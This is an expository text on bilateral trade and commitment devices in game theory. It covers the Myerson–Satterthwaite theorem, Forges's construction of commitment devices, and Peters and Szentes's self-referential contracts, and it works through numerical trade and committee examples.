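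Two strong types should always trade, since this adds 25 to the surplus and nothing to the rents. Two weak types should never trade. The other two combinations are marginal. Each adds 15 more to the rents than to the surplus, so the 25 from the strong pair can pay for only 25/15 = 5/3 of them. If each marginal pair trades with probability 5/6, the expected surplus is 25 + 5 × 5/3 = 33⅓. This is the most that any truthful rule can reach if players can refuse after learning their types. (Letting one marginal pair always trade and the other trade two thirds of the time gives the same total.)

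The rule works if the price is 20 when the buyer is weak and the seller strong, 50 when both are strong, and 80 when the buyer is strong and the seller weak. Nobody pays if there is no trade.

| Type | Payoff if truthful | Payoff from the false report | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, value 100 | (50 + 5/6 × 20)/2 = 33⅓ | (5/6 × 80)/2 = 33⅓ | 0 |
| Buyer, value 20 | 0 | (−30 − 5/6 × 60)/2 = −40 | 0 |
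| Seller, cost 0 | (50 + 5/6 × 20)/2 = 33⅓ | (5/6 × 80)/2 = 33⅓ | 0 |
| Seller, cost 80 | 0 | (−30 − 5/6 × 60)/2 = −40 | 0 |

No type gains by lying or by staying away. The strong types are exactly indifferent between telling the truth and lying, which is enough for an equilibrium. Setting the probability slightly below 5/6 would make them strictly prefer the truth, but would slightly reduce the surplus.

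The rule loses only 1⅔ of the possible 35, but one time in six, two players who could gain 20 between them must part without a deal. Both would then like to reopen it. If strong types expected the deal to be reopened, they would find imitation more attractive and the rule would fail, so the devices must also rule out a later trade.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this conflict is general. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible good, under the following assumptions:

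- Each trader knows their own valuation, and the two valuations are independent.
- Each valuation can lie anywhere in an interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
- Payoffs are linear in money, so the traders don't mind risk.
- No outsider adds money.
- A trader who expects to lose, given their own valuation, can refuse to take part.

Under these assumptions, no incentive compatible rule is ex post efficient. Whatever the bargaining procedure, some trades that would benefit both sides don't happen.

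The theorem also gives the size of the gap. Let F(t) be the probability that the seller's cost is below t, and G(t) the probability that the buyer's value is below t. An outsider who wanted to make efficient trade possible would have to add at least

∫ F(t)(1 − G(t)) dt,

where t runs from the buyer's lowest value to the seller's highest cost. The integrand is the probability that t lies between the cost and the value, in other words that both traders would accept the price t. If the two intervals are the same, the integral equals the whole expected surplus from trade, so the rents are twice what trade creates. For valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the surplus and the missing subsidy are both 1/6.

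In that case the best rule lets the traders deal only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. This yields an expected surplus of 9/64, about 84% of the efficient surplus. Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied a game that achieves this surplus, and no other bargaining game gives the traders more in total. Each trader names a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium both shade their offers. For example, a seller with cost 0 asks for 1/4, and a buyer with value 1 offers 3/4.

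The theorem does not cover the trade example, which has two types on each side, so that example needs the separate calculation above. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a two-type case where efficiency is possible. The seller's cost is 1 or 4, the buyer's value is 0 or 3, and they trade at a price of 2 if both are willing. Only the seller with cost 1 and the buyer with value 3 should trade. The weak types (cost 4 and value 0) never trade, so nobody gains by imitating them and there are no rents to pay. But if intermediate valuations are possible, however unlikely, efficiency is lost. Adding intermediate valuations to the trade example would raise the gap from 5 to about 15, because each type could then imitate one only slightly weaker than itself.

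A subsidy would solve the problem, but an intermediary has little reason to provide one. A profit-maximizing intermediary would restrict trade further, requiring a difference of at least 1/2 in the evenly spread case. The assumption about money is more open to dispute than the assumption of no subsidy. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop it and find that efficient trade is possible if the traders' preferences don't respond too strongly to their private information. A later version of the paper adds that enough risk aversion, or a large enough effect of wealth on preferences, also makes efficient trade possible, and that empirically grounded levels of risk aversion can be enough. The theorem therefore applies better to small deals between large firms than to a family selling its house.

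### Committing before learning one's type

Efficient trade fails in the example because weak types can refuse to help pay the rents. Suppose instead that the players submit their devices before either knows their own type, and each later reports their type to their device. The truthfulness inequalities still apply, because the devices can't verify these reports. But each player now decides whether to take part based on their expected payoff across both of their possible types.

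Trade can then be efficient at prices of 25, 50 and 75 instead of 20, 50 and 80. A weak buyer trades half the time and loses 5 when she does, so she expects −2.5. A strong buyer gains 50 or 25, depending on the seller's cost, and expects 37.5. She would expect the same if she imitated the weak type, since she would gain 75 half the time. A weak buyer who claimed to be strong would expect −42.5. The seller's figures are the same. When they commit, each player expects (−2.5 + 37.5)/2 = 17.5, so together they expect the full 35.

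No efficient and truthful rule for this example can avoid losses, because the expected payoffs of the two weak types add up to −5 or less. The 5 is the same gap between rents and surplus as before.

d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, published in 1979, give a general recipe for efficient rules of this sort when types are independent. Each player receives a payment equal to the expected effect of their report on everyone else's payoffs, and the others fund it. A player's own payment then makes them care about the total surplus, so they want the rule to have the right information. In the trade example, a buyer who reports 100 instead of 20 makes the seller part with the good in the case where it costs him 80. This happens half the time, so the recipe charges her 40 more. A seller who reports 0 instead of 80 raises the buyer's expected value from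 50 to 60, so he receives 10 more. With a fixed payment to equalize the two sides, weak types expect −7.5 and strong types 42.5. This is harder on the weak types than the three prices above, which take advantage of there being only two types, but the recipe also works when there are many.

Vickrey had shown that trade can't in general be efficient without a subsidy if honesty has to be the best choice whatever the others report. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet avoided the subsidy by requiring honesty to be best only on average, when the others are honest. They knew that some players might then do worse than if they had stayed out, and wrote that it was "even difficult to make some conjecture" about when this could be prevented. The 1983 theorem answered that question for a buyer and a seller.

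A buyer who already knows that her value is 20 expects −2.5 from taking part and 0 from refusing, so she refuses. If both weak types stay away, only the two strong types trade, and the expected surplus falls to 25. Players who already know their types therefore do better with the rule whose expected surplus is 33⅓.

Early commitment is realistic when players would normally sign a contract before learning their types. Two firms may sign a supply agreement before the supplier knows next year's costs, and business partners may agree, when founding a company, on how to buy each other out. Early commitment is much less realistic for someone selling a house they have lived in for years, who already knows its condition. The contract also has to remain binding once the types are known, because a player who turns out to have a weak type will want to leave.

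The players don't need to be completely ignorant, however. At the prices above, a buyer gains by signing if she thinks there is at least a 1 in 16 chance that her value will turn out to be 100. Knowing less can also help traders who never learn their exact valuations. For valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, *Information structures in bilateral trade* (2023) gives an example in which coarser information raises the surplus to 88.9% of the efficient level by reducing the rents. The surplus reaches this level if, for example, the buyer learns only whether her value is above 1/3, the seller learns only whether his cost is below 2/3, and they trade at a price of 1/2 when both answers are yes.

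### When types are correlated

So far the buyer's value and the seller's cost have been independent, but they are often correlated, for example because a better product is both worth more and costs more to make. Suppose the value and the cost in the trade example are both low or both high with probability 3/5, instead of 1/2. Efficient trade is then possible at the prices 20, 50 and 80, even if both marginal pairs always trade. A strong buyer now meets a low-cost seller with probability only 2/5. Her expected gain is 2/5 × 50 + 3/5 × 20 = 32 if she reports honestly and 2/5 × 80 = 32 if she imitates a weak buyer, so she gains nothing by lying.

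If the link is weaker than this, no payments between the two players are enough. If low values tend to go with high costs, the problem is worse than under independence.

An outsider who takes bets can deter lying even when the link between value and cost is much weaker. Suppose the value and cost match with probability 51%. A buyer who reports 20 must also accept a bet on the seller's report. She wins about 960 if he reports a cost of 0 and loses about 1,000 if he reports 80. A buyer whose value is 20 thinks a cost of 0 has a 51% chance, so she expects to break even. A buyer whose value is 100 thinks it has a 49% chance, so she expects to lose about 39 on the bet, which cancels what she would gain by lying. The seller can't take the other side of the bet, because his own report decides who wins.

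In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) studied a seller facing bidders who know something about each other that the seller doesn't. They identified exactly when a well-designed auction earns as much, on average, as it would if the seller knew what every bidder would pay, which leaves the bidders no information rents.

The bets in the example are about ten times the highest value of the good. Few buyers could cover such a loss, and even fewer would risk it for so little in return. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. It adds that extraction also fails if payments depend on the bids alone, as they do in most popular auctions.

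The bets also require precise knowledge of what players believe. If a buyer with value 20 thinks the low cost has a 50% chance instead of 51%, she expects to lose about 20 on the bet and won't take part. And a bet can't separate a buyer with value 100 from a buyer with value 20 if they have the same beliefs about the seller, because both expect the same payoff from it. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that Cremer and McLean's result depends on which probability distributions one considers possible, and on whether players' beliefs about others determine their own preferences.

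Correlation is therefore most useful when it is strong and well documented, such as when a published commodity price drives both the value and the cost. Modest payments may then be enough, and the players may not need an outsider.

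## Building commitments that sustain an outcome

The second-best rule for the trade example passes both tests, but the players still need devices that carry it out without an intermediary to collect their reports. Forges's 2013 theorem shows that such devices exist for all feasible payoffs that pass both tests, and that players who commit at the interim stage can't reach any other payoffs in equilibrium.

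Equilibrium here means a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the commitment game. In *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Celik and Peters mention a parallel extension by Peters, also from 2013, that uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium. That concept also restricts what players may believe and do after an unexpected move.

### Devices for the trade example

The buyer can choose a device labelled "value 20" or one labelled "value 100", and the seller can choose "cost 0" or "cost 80". Together, these devices are called the family. Each device also carries a whole number from 1 to 6, which its owner picks by rolling a die and keeps sealed. Either player can decline to commit, in which case the buyer chooses directly whether to pay, or the seller whether to hand over the good. The table shows what the devices do.

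| | Seller: "cost 0" | Seller: "cost 80" | Seller: anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer: "value 20" | trade at 20 unless the dice fail | no trade | buyer pays nothing |
| Buyer: "value 100" | trade at 50 | trade at 80 unless the dice fail | buyer pays nothing |
| Buyer: anything else | seller keeps the good | seller keeps the good | each acts freely |

The deal fails if the two numbers add up to 6 or 12. Whatever number one player picks, exactly one of the other's six numbers makes the deal fail, so the chance of failure is 1/6 if either player rolls fairly. This gives the marginal pairs the required 5/6 chance of trading. Everyone choosing the label that matches their type is then an equilibrium, with an expected surplus of 33⅓.

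Without the dice, the devices would have to let each pair of labels either always trade or never trade. Only one of the two marginal pairs could then trade, because letting both trade would require rents of 40, more than the surplus of 35. The best expected surplus would be 30.

The numbers have to stay sealed until both players have committed. If the buyer could see the seller's number first, she would choose her own to make sure the deal went through. If her value were 100, she would then expect 35 from the honest label and 40 from the label "value 20", so she would lie.

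Strong types are indifferent between the two labels. Players who worry about this can each pick a number from 1 to 5 instead, and let the deal fail if the two numbers add up to 5 or 10. Marginal pairs then trade with probability 4/5. A buyer with value 100 expects 33 if she is honest and 32 if she lies, and the expected surplus falls only to 33.

A trusted adviser who only recommended actions could not replace the devices. Kalai and colleagues make this point about fight-or-relinquish, where each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does. A player told to relinquish would fight anyway, so the players would still get 2 each. Likewise, a buyer told to pay for the good would keep her money.

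### The general construction

Let μ be any outcome rule that passes both tests. For each player j, let τ_j be a punishment policy that passes the punishment test, such as the one found by the linear programme. The devices are as follows.

1. Give every player i one family device for each of i's possible types, labelled with that type.
2. If all the submitted devices belong to the family, they draw an action profile from μ(s), where s is the combination of labels, and each device plays its owner's part.
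3. If exactly one player j submits a device from outside the family, the others' devices draw their actions from τ_j(s_−j), where s_−j is the combination of labels on the punishers' own devices.
4. If two or more players submit devices from outside the family, the remaining devices can do anything, since no player can bring this about by deviating alone.
5. Give every player a neutral device for each action, so that they can also play the base game without committing.

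If every type submits the family device with its own label, the players get the payoffs x that the rule μ yields. We still need to check that no type t_j of player j wants to do anything else.

Player j of type t_j could submit the family device for another type s_j. The other devices respond as they would to an honest player of type s_j, so the actions come from μ(s_j, t_−j). Her expected payoff is the right-hand side of the incentive compatibility inequality, which is at most x_j(t_j).

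She could also submit a neutral device for some action a_j. The others notice this and switch to τ_j, so her expected payoff is E[u_j(t, a_j, τ_j(t_−j)) | t_j]. This is at most x_j(t_j) for every a_j by interim individual rationality. Randomising among these deviations only averages their payoffs, so it doesn't help either. The honest choices therefore form an equilibrium.

The devices must make the same random draw for their actions to fit together. Using Forges's notation, DiGiovanni and Clifton write a device's response as a function of the other players' devices and a signal c from a trustworthy random source. They note that Forges conditions this source on the players' types. If nobody can verify types, the source has to get them from the players' choices of device. If it had access to the true types, it could carry out the efficient rule without relying on players to be honest, and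 the incentive compatibility condition would be unnecessary. Players can also create the randomness themselves, as they do with dice in the trade example.

### Keeping the punishers' types hidden

The proof assumes that a deviator chooses one action knowing only her own type. She could do better with a device that responded to the labels on the punishers' devices, because it could select a different action for each combination of their types. In the earlier example where a deviator earns 1 for guessing the punisher's type, she would always guess correctly with such a device.

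The general construction avoids this by excluding such devices. A player outside the family can choose only a neutral device, which plays the same action whatever the labels are. This is enough for the theorem, which requires only that some set of devices sustains the payoffs, but the restriction may be hard to impose on players who write their own contracts. Kalai and colleagues suggest another approach to a related problem, in which a device reads the punisher's random choice of action. A player could choose a device that punishes any opposing device for responding to that choice.

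The trade example doesn't need these precautions, at least for the labels. The seller punishes the buyer by keeping the good, whatever his cost, so knowing his cost would not help the buyer.

### One game for every outcome

So far, the family of devices depends on the outcome rule. Forges also shows that a single, universal commitment game has all of these payoffs among its equilibria. Its devices are deterministic, so each combination of devices determines every player's action, and any randomness has to come from the players' choices of device.

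With two players, one can get such a game by adding a reported type to the devices of Kalai and colleagues. A device then consists of a description x of an outcome rule, a reported type s, a number r between 0 and 1, and a fallback action b. The outcome is

f(x₁, s₁, s₂, r₁ + r₂ − ⌊r₁ + r₂⌋) if x₁ = x₂ ≠ ⊥, and (b₁, b₂) otherwise.

Here f uses the number to draw a pair of actions from the lottery that the rule assigns to the two reported types. To sustain a particular rule, each player submits the rule's description, reports their type honestly, and draws r uniformly at random. Each player also draws b from the punishment policy against the other player, and this policy may depend on the type of the player drawing b.

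This arrangement hides the punisher's type because the reported type s has no effect unless the descriptions match. A player can use the other player's report only by submitting the matching description, and the agreed rule then selects her action as well as his. If she submits a different description, she faces only his fallback action, and she has already fixed her own action.

A player gains nothing from a false report because the rule is incentive compatible. Changing r or b alone doesn't help either, for the same reasons as when types are known.

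With two players, the devices don't have to identify the deviator, because each player's fallback action punishes the other. With three or more, the punishment usually depends on who deviated. The description must then include a punishment policy against each player, and the devices punish whoever submits a description that differs from the others. The punishers' devices combine their numbers to draw from that policy, as they would for the agreed rule, and they can use each other's reported types.

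The need for infinitely many devices to produce exact lotteries matters little in practice. Kalai and colleagues show that when payoffs are known and the probabilities are multiples of 1/n, the time to compute the outcome grows only polynomially in log n. Adding a few more decimal places to the probabilities therefore takes little extra computation.

### Why no other payoffs are possible

The converse starts from any equilibrium of any commitment game in which players can decline to commit. Every type chooses a device, perhaps at random, and every combination of devices leads to actions. The equilibrium therefore assigns each combination of types a lottery over action profiles. This assignment is an outcome rule, μ, so the equilibrium payoffs are feasible.

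They are also incentive compatible. A player of type t_i could choose a device as type s_i does, and the others' devices would respond as they do to s_i. If this gave the player a higher payoff than x_i(t_i), the original choices would not be an equilibrium.

This step assumes that every type can choose the same devices and that nobody can check a type, even later. Forges and Serrano (2011), in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, point out that incentive constraints are unnecessary if types can be verified afterward. For example, a seller whose cost is 0 would have no reason to submit "cost 80" if his device made him pay a large fine when an audit later showed his true cost.

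Interim individual rationality must hold in equilibrium because each player has the option not to commit. Player j can submit a neutral device for any action. By definition, the other players' devices respond in the same way to all of j's neutral devices, so their actions depend on their own types and random choices, not on j's type or action. Their response is therefore a single punishment policy. Each type of player j could choose its best action against this policy, so its equilibrium payoff must be at least what that action would give it, as interim individual rationality requires.

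The proof uses both parts of the definition of a neutral device. If players could not choose their own actions, the condition could fail badly. Suppose every device available to the buyer made her pay the seller 50, whatever he submitted. The seller could then keep both the good and the money, and the buyer would lose 50 in equilibrium.

The choice also has to be private. In the variant of fight-or-relinquish with two styles of fighting, one player gains by copying the other's style. If the other player's device could condition on the copier's choice of style, that player would fight in the opposite style and hold the copier's payoff to 1 instead of 2. An agreement that gave the copier an expected payoff of 1, and the other player 9, would then become an equilibrium.

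### Comparing commitment with repetition

When types are hidden, endlessly repeated play and one-shot commitments can sustain different payoffs even if the punishments are equally strong. Forges and Salomon study repeated games with independent private values and uniform punishments, in which players care about their average payoff over endless rounds. They find that payoffs x are equilibrium payoffs if and only if some outcome rule μ produces them and satisfies

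x_i(t_i) ≥ E[max{u_i(t_i, μ(s_i, t_−i)), v_i(t_i)}]

for every player i and all types t_i and s_i, including s_i = t_i. Here v_i(t_i) is the player's known-types minmax payoff, and the expectation is over the other players' types.

Every equilibrium of the repeated game has the same payoffs as one in which all players reveal their types at the start, play according to μ for ever, and punish anyone who departs from it. Concealing a type for longer gains nothing, because players' beliefs about each other eventually settle down and, with private values, learning the others' types at that point would not change a player's payoff from the plan they are following. Revealing information gradually over the opening rounds doesn't help either, since those rounds don't affect a long-run average.

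The inequality differs from incentive compatibility in having a maximum inside the expectation, because a player who lies about their type can stop pretending, as in Koren's example. Even an honest player can leave a repeated arrangement, so the rule must give every player at least v_i(t_i) for every combination of types, not just on average.

The example of the department that needs a committee representative shows how much this matters. Suppose each member is either relaxed, valuing free time at 1/2, or busy, valuing it at 3. The members agree that if both are relaxed, they toss a coin to decide who attends. If only one is relaxed, that member attends, and if both are busy, nobody does. The table gives a relaxed member's payoffs from being honest and from claiming to be busy.

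| Other member | Honest | Lies, bound by a device | Lies, repeated play |
|---|---|---|---|
| relaxed | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| busy | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With devices, the lie is risky because two members who both claim to be busy end up without a representative. Honesty is best as long as the other member is relaxed with probability at most 2/3. In repeated play, a liar who finds that the other member is busy can start attending after all. She then loses nothing by lying, so the agreement fails no matter how rare relaxed members are.

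Forges and Salomon show that the repeated game may have no equilibrium. If busy members value their time highly enough, they accept only agreements under which a relaxed colleague almost always attends. A relaxed member can therefore get close to 1.5 from another relaxed member by claiming to be busy. If both members are likely enough to be relaxed, an agreement has to give each of them nearly 1.5 when both are relaxed, which is impossible because their payoffs add up to at most 2.5. The commitment game, however, always has an equilibrium, because any equilibrium of the base game gives payoffs that meet the conditions of Forges's theorem.

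*Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* states that, under these assumptions, commitments can sustain every equilibrium payoff of the repeated game, but the repeated game cannot sustain every payoff that commitments can. Without the assumption of uniform punishments, repetition may allow harsher punishments, as it did for types h and l, and commitments then no longer sustain every equilibrium payoff of the repeated game.

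The result also depends on players giving no extra weight to early rounds. Forges and Salomon show that it doesn't carry over to players who discount the future, even if they are very patient. In the committee game, such players have equilibria that resemble a war of attrition, where each member holds out, hoping the other will give in and attend.

Repetition would be enough to sustain the second-best rule in the trade example if the same buyer and seller could trade a new good in every round. Every sale under that rule is at a price acceptable to both sides, so an honest player never wants to leave. A weak type who claims to be strong can refuse to trade at the bad prices, but still gains nothing by lying. For a single sale, the players need commitment devices.

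### Exact copies and competing agreements

The family devices in this construction recognise only one another. DiGiovanni and Clifton explain that this restriction lets the theorem avoid circular promises, but also rules out cooperation with other devices that would make the same decisions. Suppose the seller's lawyer describes the price for two strong types as "halfway between 20 and 80" and the buyer's lawyer writes "50". The contracts mean the same thing, but because their wording differs, the devices don't trade and the players lose the whole surplus.

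DiGiovanni and Clifton report that Peters and Szentes criticised earlier constructions on these grounds. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* also warns that agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Programs that test another program's behaviour instead of comparing texts are less fragile.

Careful drafting can't settle which agreement the players choose, because every rule that passes the tests has its own equilibrium, and so does refusing to trade. Even the rules that reach the full 33⅓, all of which give the weak types nothing, divide the gains differently between the strong types. Under the best such rule for a buyer with value 100, a weak buyer and a strong seller always trade, while a strong buyer and a weak seller trade two thirds of the time. The buyer with value 100 then expects 40, and a seller with cost 0 expects 26⅔. The best rule for that seller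 reverses these figures. If each player submits the description of their own favourite rule, they don't trade at all.

Kalai and colleagues' solution is for the players to talk beforehand, but this is harder when types are hidden, because what players ask for can reveal their type. A buyer with value 20 gets nothing under any of the rules that reach 33⅓, so a buyer who argues hard for one of them probably has value 100. A seller who infers this may stop discussing the rule and hold out for a price close to 100.

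One way to avoid this problem is to offer fewer contracts. Kalai and colleagues suggest device spaces that allow only efficient outcomes, or only outcomes that are fair in some sense. If an estate agent offered a single standard contract, the problem would disappear, but whoever drafted the contract would also decide how the buyer and the seller share the gains.

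## Writing commitments that other players can read

The devices in the trade example recognise one another because someone designed them together. In an ordinary negotiation, each side drafts its own contract and can put anything in it. Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, let players write any contract that is a finite text in a formal language, and each contract can depend on the text of every other. If all payoffs are known, a folk theorem again holds. If types are hidden, players can sustain fewer outcomes than with Forges's devices, because a contract that varies with its author's type reveals that type to everyone who reads it.

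### One language for every game

The working paper, Peters and Szentes (2009), uses a tax law as an example. People who work in Pennsylvania but live in another state pay no Pennsylvania tax if their home state has a reciprocal agreement. "Reciprocal" is hard to define exactly here. If the other state exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania could tax that state's residents without losing the exemption for its own. The other state therefore needs a law like Pennsylvania's, so the definition of a reciprocal law has to mention reciprocal laws.

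Peters and Szentes want one language, fixed in advance for all games, in which players can already write every term that a modeller would otherwise have to add. For example, a modeller could add a contract called "reciprocal" to a list of unconditional ones and declare that two states that both choose it exempt each other. Peters and Szentes object that this comes close to assuming the result. It also takes more special terms as games become more complicated. If one state should grant a full exemption and the other a partial one, each law has to refer to the other by its own name. Private information and punishments that depend on who deviated need further terms.

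A fixed language also lets one prove that some outcomes cannot be sustained. Tennenholtz's theorem shows that programs can sustain certain payoffs, but it doesn't rule out equilibria in which a player gets less than the minmax payoff. Ruling these out requires knowing every program a deviator could have written.

### A contract that refers to itself

Players write contracts in the language of arithmetic, which has whole numbers, the usual operations, and logical terms such as "and", "not" and "there is". Every contract is a finite string of symbols, so one can give each possible text its own number, called its Gödel code. A contract takes the codes of the other players' contracts and returns an action for its owner, or a set of actions to choose from. It is definable if a formula in the language expresses this rule. For example, the rule "return 0 for even x and 1 for odd x" can be written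 as the formula "y is 0 or 1, and there is a z such that 2z = x + y".

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player would like to write "cooperate if the other contract has the same code as this one". The language has no phrase for "this one". Inserting the contract's own code doesn't work either, because the insertion changes the text and therefore its code. Peters and Szentes solve this with a template that has a blank for a number. Let [T] be the code of a text T, let ⟨n⟩ be the text whose code is n, and let ⟨n⟩(m) be that text with the number m written in its blank.

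1. Write a template T with a blank x: "Cooperate if the other contract's code is [⟨x⟩(x)]. Otherwise be aggressive." To find the code it asks for, one takes text number x, writes x in that text's blank, and looks up the code of the result.
2. Find the template's own code, k = [T]. The template isn't yet a contract, because it has a blank, but it is a text and so has a code.
3. Write k in the blank. This gives a complete contract, T(k).
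4. Check which code T(k) asks for. Text number k is the template, and writing k in its blank gives T(k). The contract therefore cooperates exactly when the other contract's code is [T(k)], its own code.

Real codes are enormous, but suppose the template has code 5,000 and the completed contract has code 7,000. The only code that appears in the contract is 5,000, but anyone who follows the contract's instructions will compute 7,000, which is the contract's own code.

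If both players submit T(k), both cooperate and get 3. Any other text has a different code, so a player who submits one against T(k) faces aggression and gets at most 1.

The method also works when players have different roles. Each player's template has a blank for the code of every player's template, and the completed contracts refer to one another. Each contract counts how many players have submitted an unexpected text. If exactly one has, it carries out its owner's part of that player's punishment. Otherwise, it selects the agreed action. The language can also express the coin tosses that Kalai and colleagues use, provided all the probabilities are ratios of whole numbers.

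A definable contract can even depend on whether the other contract describes a particular function, however that function is worded. This would help the two lawyers who wrote "50" and "halfway between 20 and 80". Peters and Szentes prefer definable contracts to programs because no program can make this comparison reliably for all other programs, and some programs never finish running. But a definable contract may have a definite meaning that no procedure can work out, which would be awkward for a court. The contracts in Peters and Szentes's equilibria don't have this problem, since a computer could carry them out.

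### What a contract reveals

When types are hidden, the game has two stages. The players, who already know their own types, first submit contracts simultaneously. Each contract limits its owner to a set of one or more actions, and that set depends on the other players' contracts. The players then see all the contracts and simultaneously choose actions from their allowed sets.

One player's action can depend on another's type only through the text of the other's contract. To keep track of this, define

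K_i(t_i) = the set of player i's types that submit the same contract as type t_i.

These sets divide player i's types into groups, which together form the information partition. If buyers with values 20 and 100 submit different contracts, the groups are {20} and {100}, and anyone who reads the buyer's contract learns her value. If both submit the same contract, the only group is {20, 100}. The seller then learns nothing from her contract, and neither his contract nor his later choice can depend on her value.

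Two types that want to look alike must submit the same contract, so if they want to act differently afterwards, the contract has to leave some actions open. Leaving actions open also helps with punishment. A deviator who reads a contract that names a single action can prepare the best reply to it, but if the contract allows two actions, the punisher can choose between them in secret.

### The two conditions

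Suppose that every type submits the contract expected of it. Let R_i(t) be the set of actions that player i's contract leaves open, and let μ(t) be the actions that the players finally choose. The first condition is that no type gains by submitting another type's contract:

x_i(t_i) ≥ E[ max over a_i in R_i(s_i, t_−i) of E[u_i(t, a_i, μ_−i(s_i, t_−i)) | t_i, K_−i(t_−i)] | t_i ].

On the right-hand side, a player of type t_i has submitted the contract of type s_i. She learns from the other contracts which group K_−i(t_−i) the others' types belong to, then picks the best action that her own contract still allows. The outer expectation is over the contracts she might read. If contracts leave players no choice of action, this is ordinary incentive compatibility. The condition must also hold when s_i = t_i, so honest players' later choices must be best replies.

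The second condition is that no type gains by submitting any other contract. An unexpected contract gives its author a set of actions f(t_−i), which can vary with the contracts the others submit. The others respond with punishing actions τ_i(f, t_−i). For every possible f,

x_i(t_i) ≥ E[ max over a_i in f(t_−i) of E[u_i(t, a_i, τ_i(f, t_−i)) | t_i, K_−i(t_−i)] | t_i ].

In interim individual rationality, the maximum is outside the whole expectation because the deviator chooses one action knowing only her own type. Here the maximum is inside the outer expectation because she can choose a different action for each set of contracts she reads. She can gain more when the punishers' contracts reveal more.

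Peters and Szentes prove that players can sustain an outcome rule if and only if some information partition, sets of open actions and punishments satisfy both conditions. The proof covers equilibria in which each type submits one definite contract, though players may randomise when they choose among the open actions.

The punishers' contracts can read the deviator's contract, but she can keep their response from depending on what she commits to. A lemma in the paper shows that, for any contracts the others submit, there is a fixed response P such that, whatever commitment f the deviator wants, she can write a contract that gives her f and provokes exactly P. The sets of actions the punishers' contracts leave them are then the same for every f, though their final choices from those sets may still depend on f. For example, if a deviator wins by matching the punisher's choice of heads or tails,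 the lemma rules out a punisher's contract that always detects what hers will do and commits to the opposite, which would make her lose every time.

The proof uses self-reference again. Suppose no such P exists. Then for every response P, there is some commitment f_P that the deviator cannot obtain together with P. She could write a contract that refers to its own code, computes the other contracts' response P to it, and commits her to f_P. She would then obtain f_P together with P, a contradiction. She can write this contract because she knows which texts the others submit in equilibrium and can copy them into her own. The punishers are at a disadvantage because their contracts must handle every text she might write.

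The players' freedom to write whatever commitments they like therefore protects a player who declines to commit, much as neutral devices do in the work of Kalai and colleagues.

### Why fewer outcomes survive

An example from the working paper shows the disadvantage of revealing types. Player 1's type is red or blue with equal probability. Player 1 chooses top or bottom, and player 2, who has no private information, chooses left or right. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

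| | Red: left | Red: right | Blue: left | Blue: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| bottom | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The players would do best by playing top and left for red, and bottom and right for blue, which gives each of them 3. A central mechanism designer, an outsider who collects reports and enforces instructions, could achieve this. Player 1 would report honestly because lying would lower their payoff from 3 to 2. If either player refused to take part, both would play the base game without commitments and randomise equally. Player 1's expected payoff would then be 1 and player 2's would be 2.5, so both prefer to take part.

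Contracts can't sustain this outcome. Player 2's action has to depend on player 1's type, so the red and blue types must submit different contracts. But then player 2 can submit a contract that leaves both actions open, read player 1's contract, and learn the type. Suppose the type is red, and player 1 punishes by playing top with probability π. Player 2 gets 4 − π from left and 5π − 1 from right. The larger of these payoffs is smallest at π = 5/6, where both equal 19/6, or about 3.17. The calculation for blue is the same with the actions reversed. So player 2 gets more than 3 by deviating, whatever the punishment.

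If the type stayed hidden, player 1 could punish by playing bottom when red and top when blue. Player 2 would then get 4 or −1 with equal probability from either action, an average of only 1.5. Forges's devices sustain the outcome because a deviator can't read the label on player 1's device. (In the earlier guessing example, likewise, a deviator who learns the punisher's type gets 1 instead of 1/2.)

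Player 1 could hide its type by submitting the same contract for both types, but then player 2's action could not depend on the type. Each action suits only one type. The players' payoffs total 6 when the action suits the type and at most 3 when it doesn't, so the total would average at most 4.5 instead of 6.

Revealing a player's type does no harm if the punishment works on a deviator who knows that type. In a companion example, both players get 0 whenever player 1 is red and chooses bottom, or is blue and chooses top. Player 1 can therefore hold player 2 to 0 without hiding its type, and contracts sustain a payoff of 3 for each player.

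Contracts can also reveal some types and hide others. Suppose there is a third, equally likely type, green, for which both players get 3 from top and right and 0 from anything else. Red and blue can submit the same contract, which leaves both actions open, and both players then randomise equally, as they would without commitments. Green can submit a different contract, which plays top if player 2's contract is the expected one and bottom otherwise. Player 2's expected contract plays right in response. Red and blue expect 1 each, and would get −1 and 0 respectively by submitting green's contract. The working paper's own three-type example doesn't work with the numbers given, because the two types that share a contract would get 2 and 3, instead of 1, by imitating the third.

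This slip doesn't affect the main result. The published version also concludes that contracts generally sustain fewer outcomes than a central designer could.

### Where readable contracts cost nothing

Peters and Szentes show that no sustainable outcomes are lost when types are independent and values are private. The punishers can replace any punishment that varies with their types by an equivalent random draw, made after the contracts are public.

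The trade example meets both assumptions, so readable contracts can sustain the rule that yields 33⅓. The players can write their dice rolls into the contracts, as long as they submit the contracts simultaneously. If a buyer's contract read the seller's number before setting its own, its text would be different, so the seller's contract would not trade with it.

The same can hold even when one player's information matters to the other. For example, a seller's contract might reveal that a used car is in good condition, but a buyer who has broken the agreement can't use this information if the seller won't sell her the car.

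### Hiding types from the player who deviates

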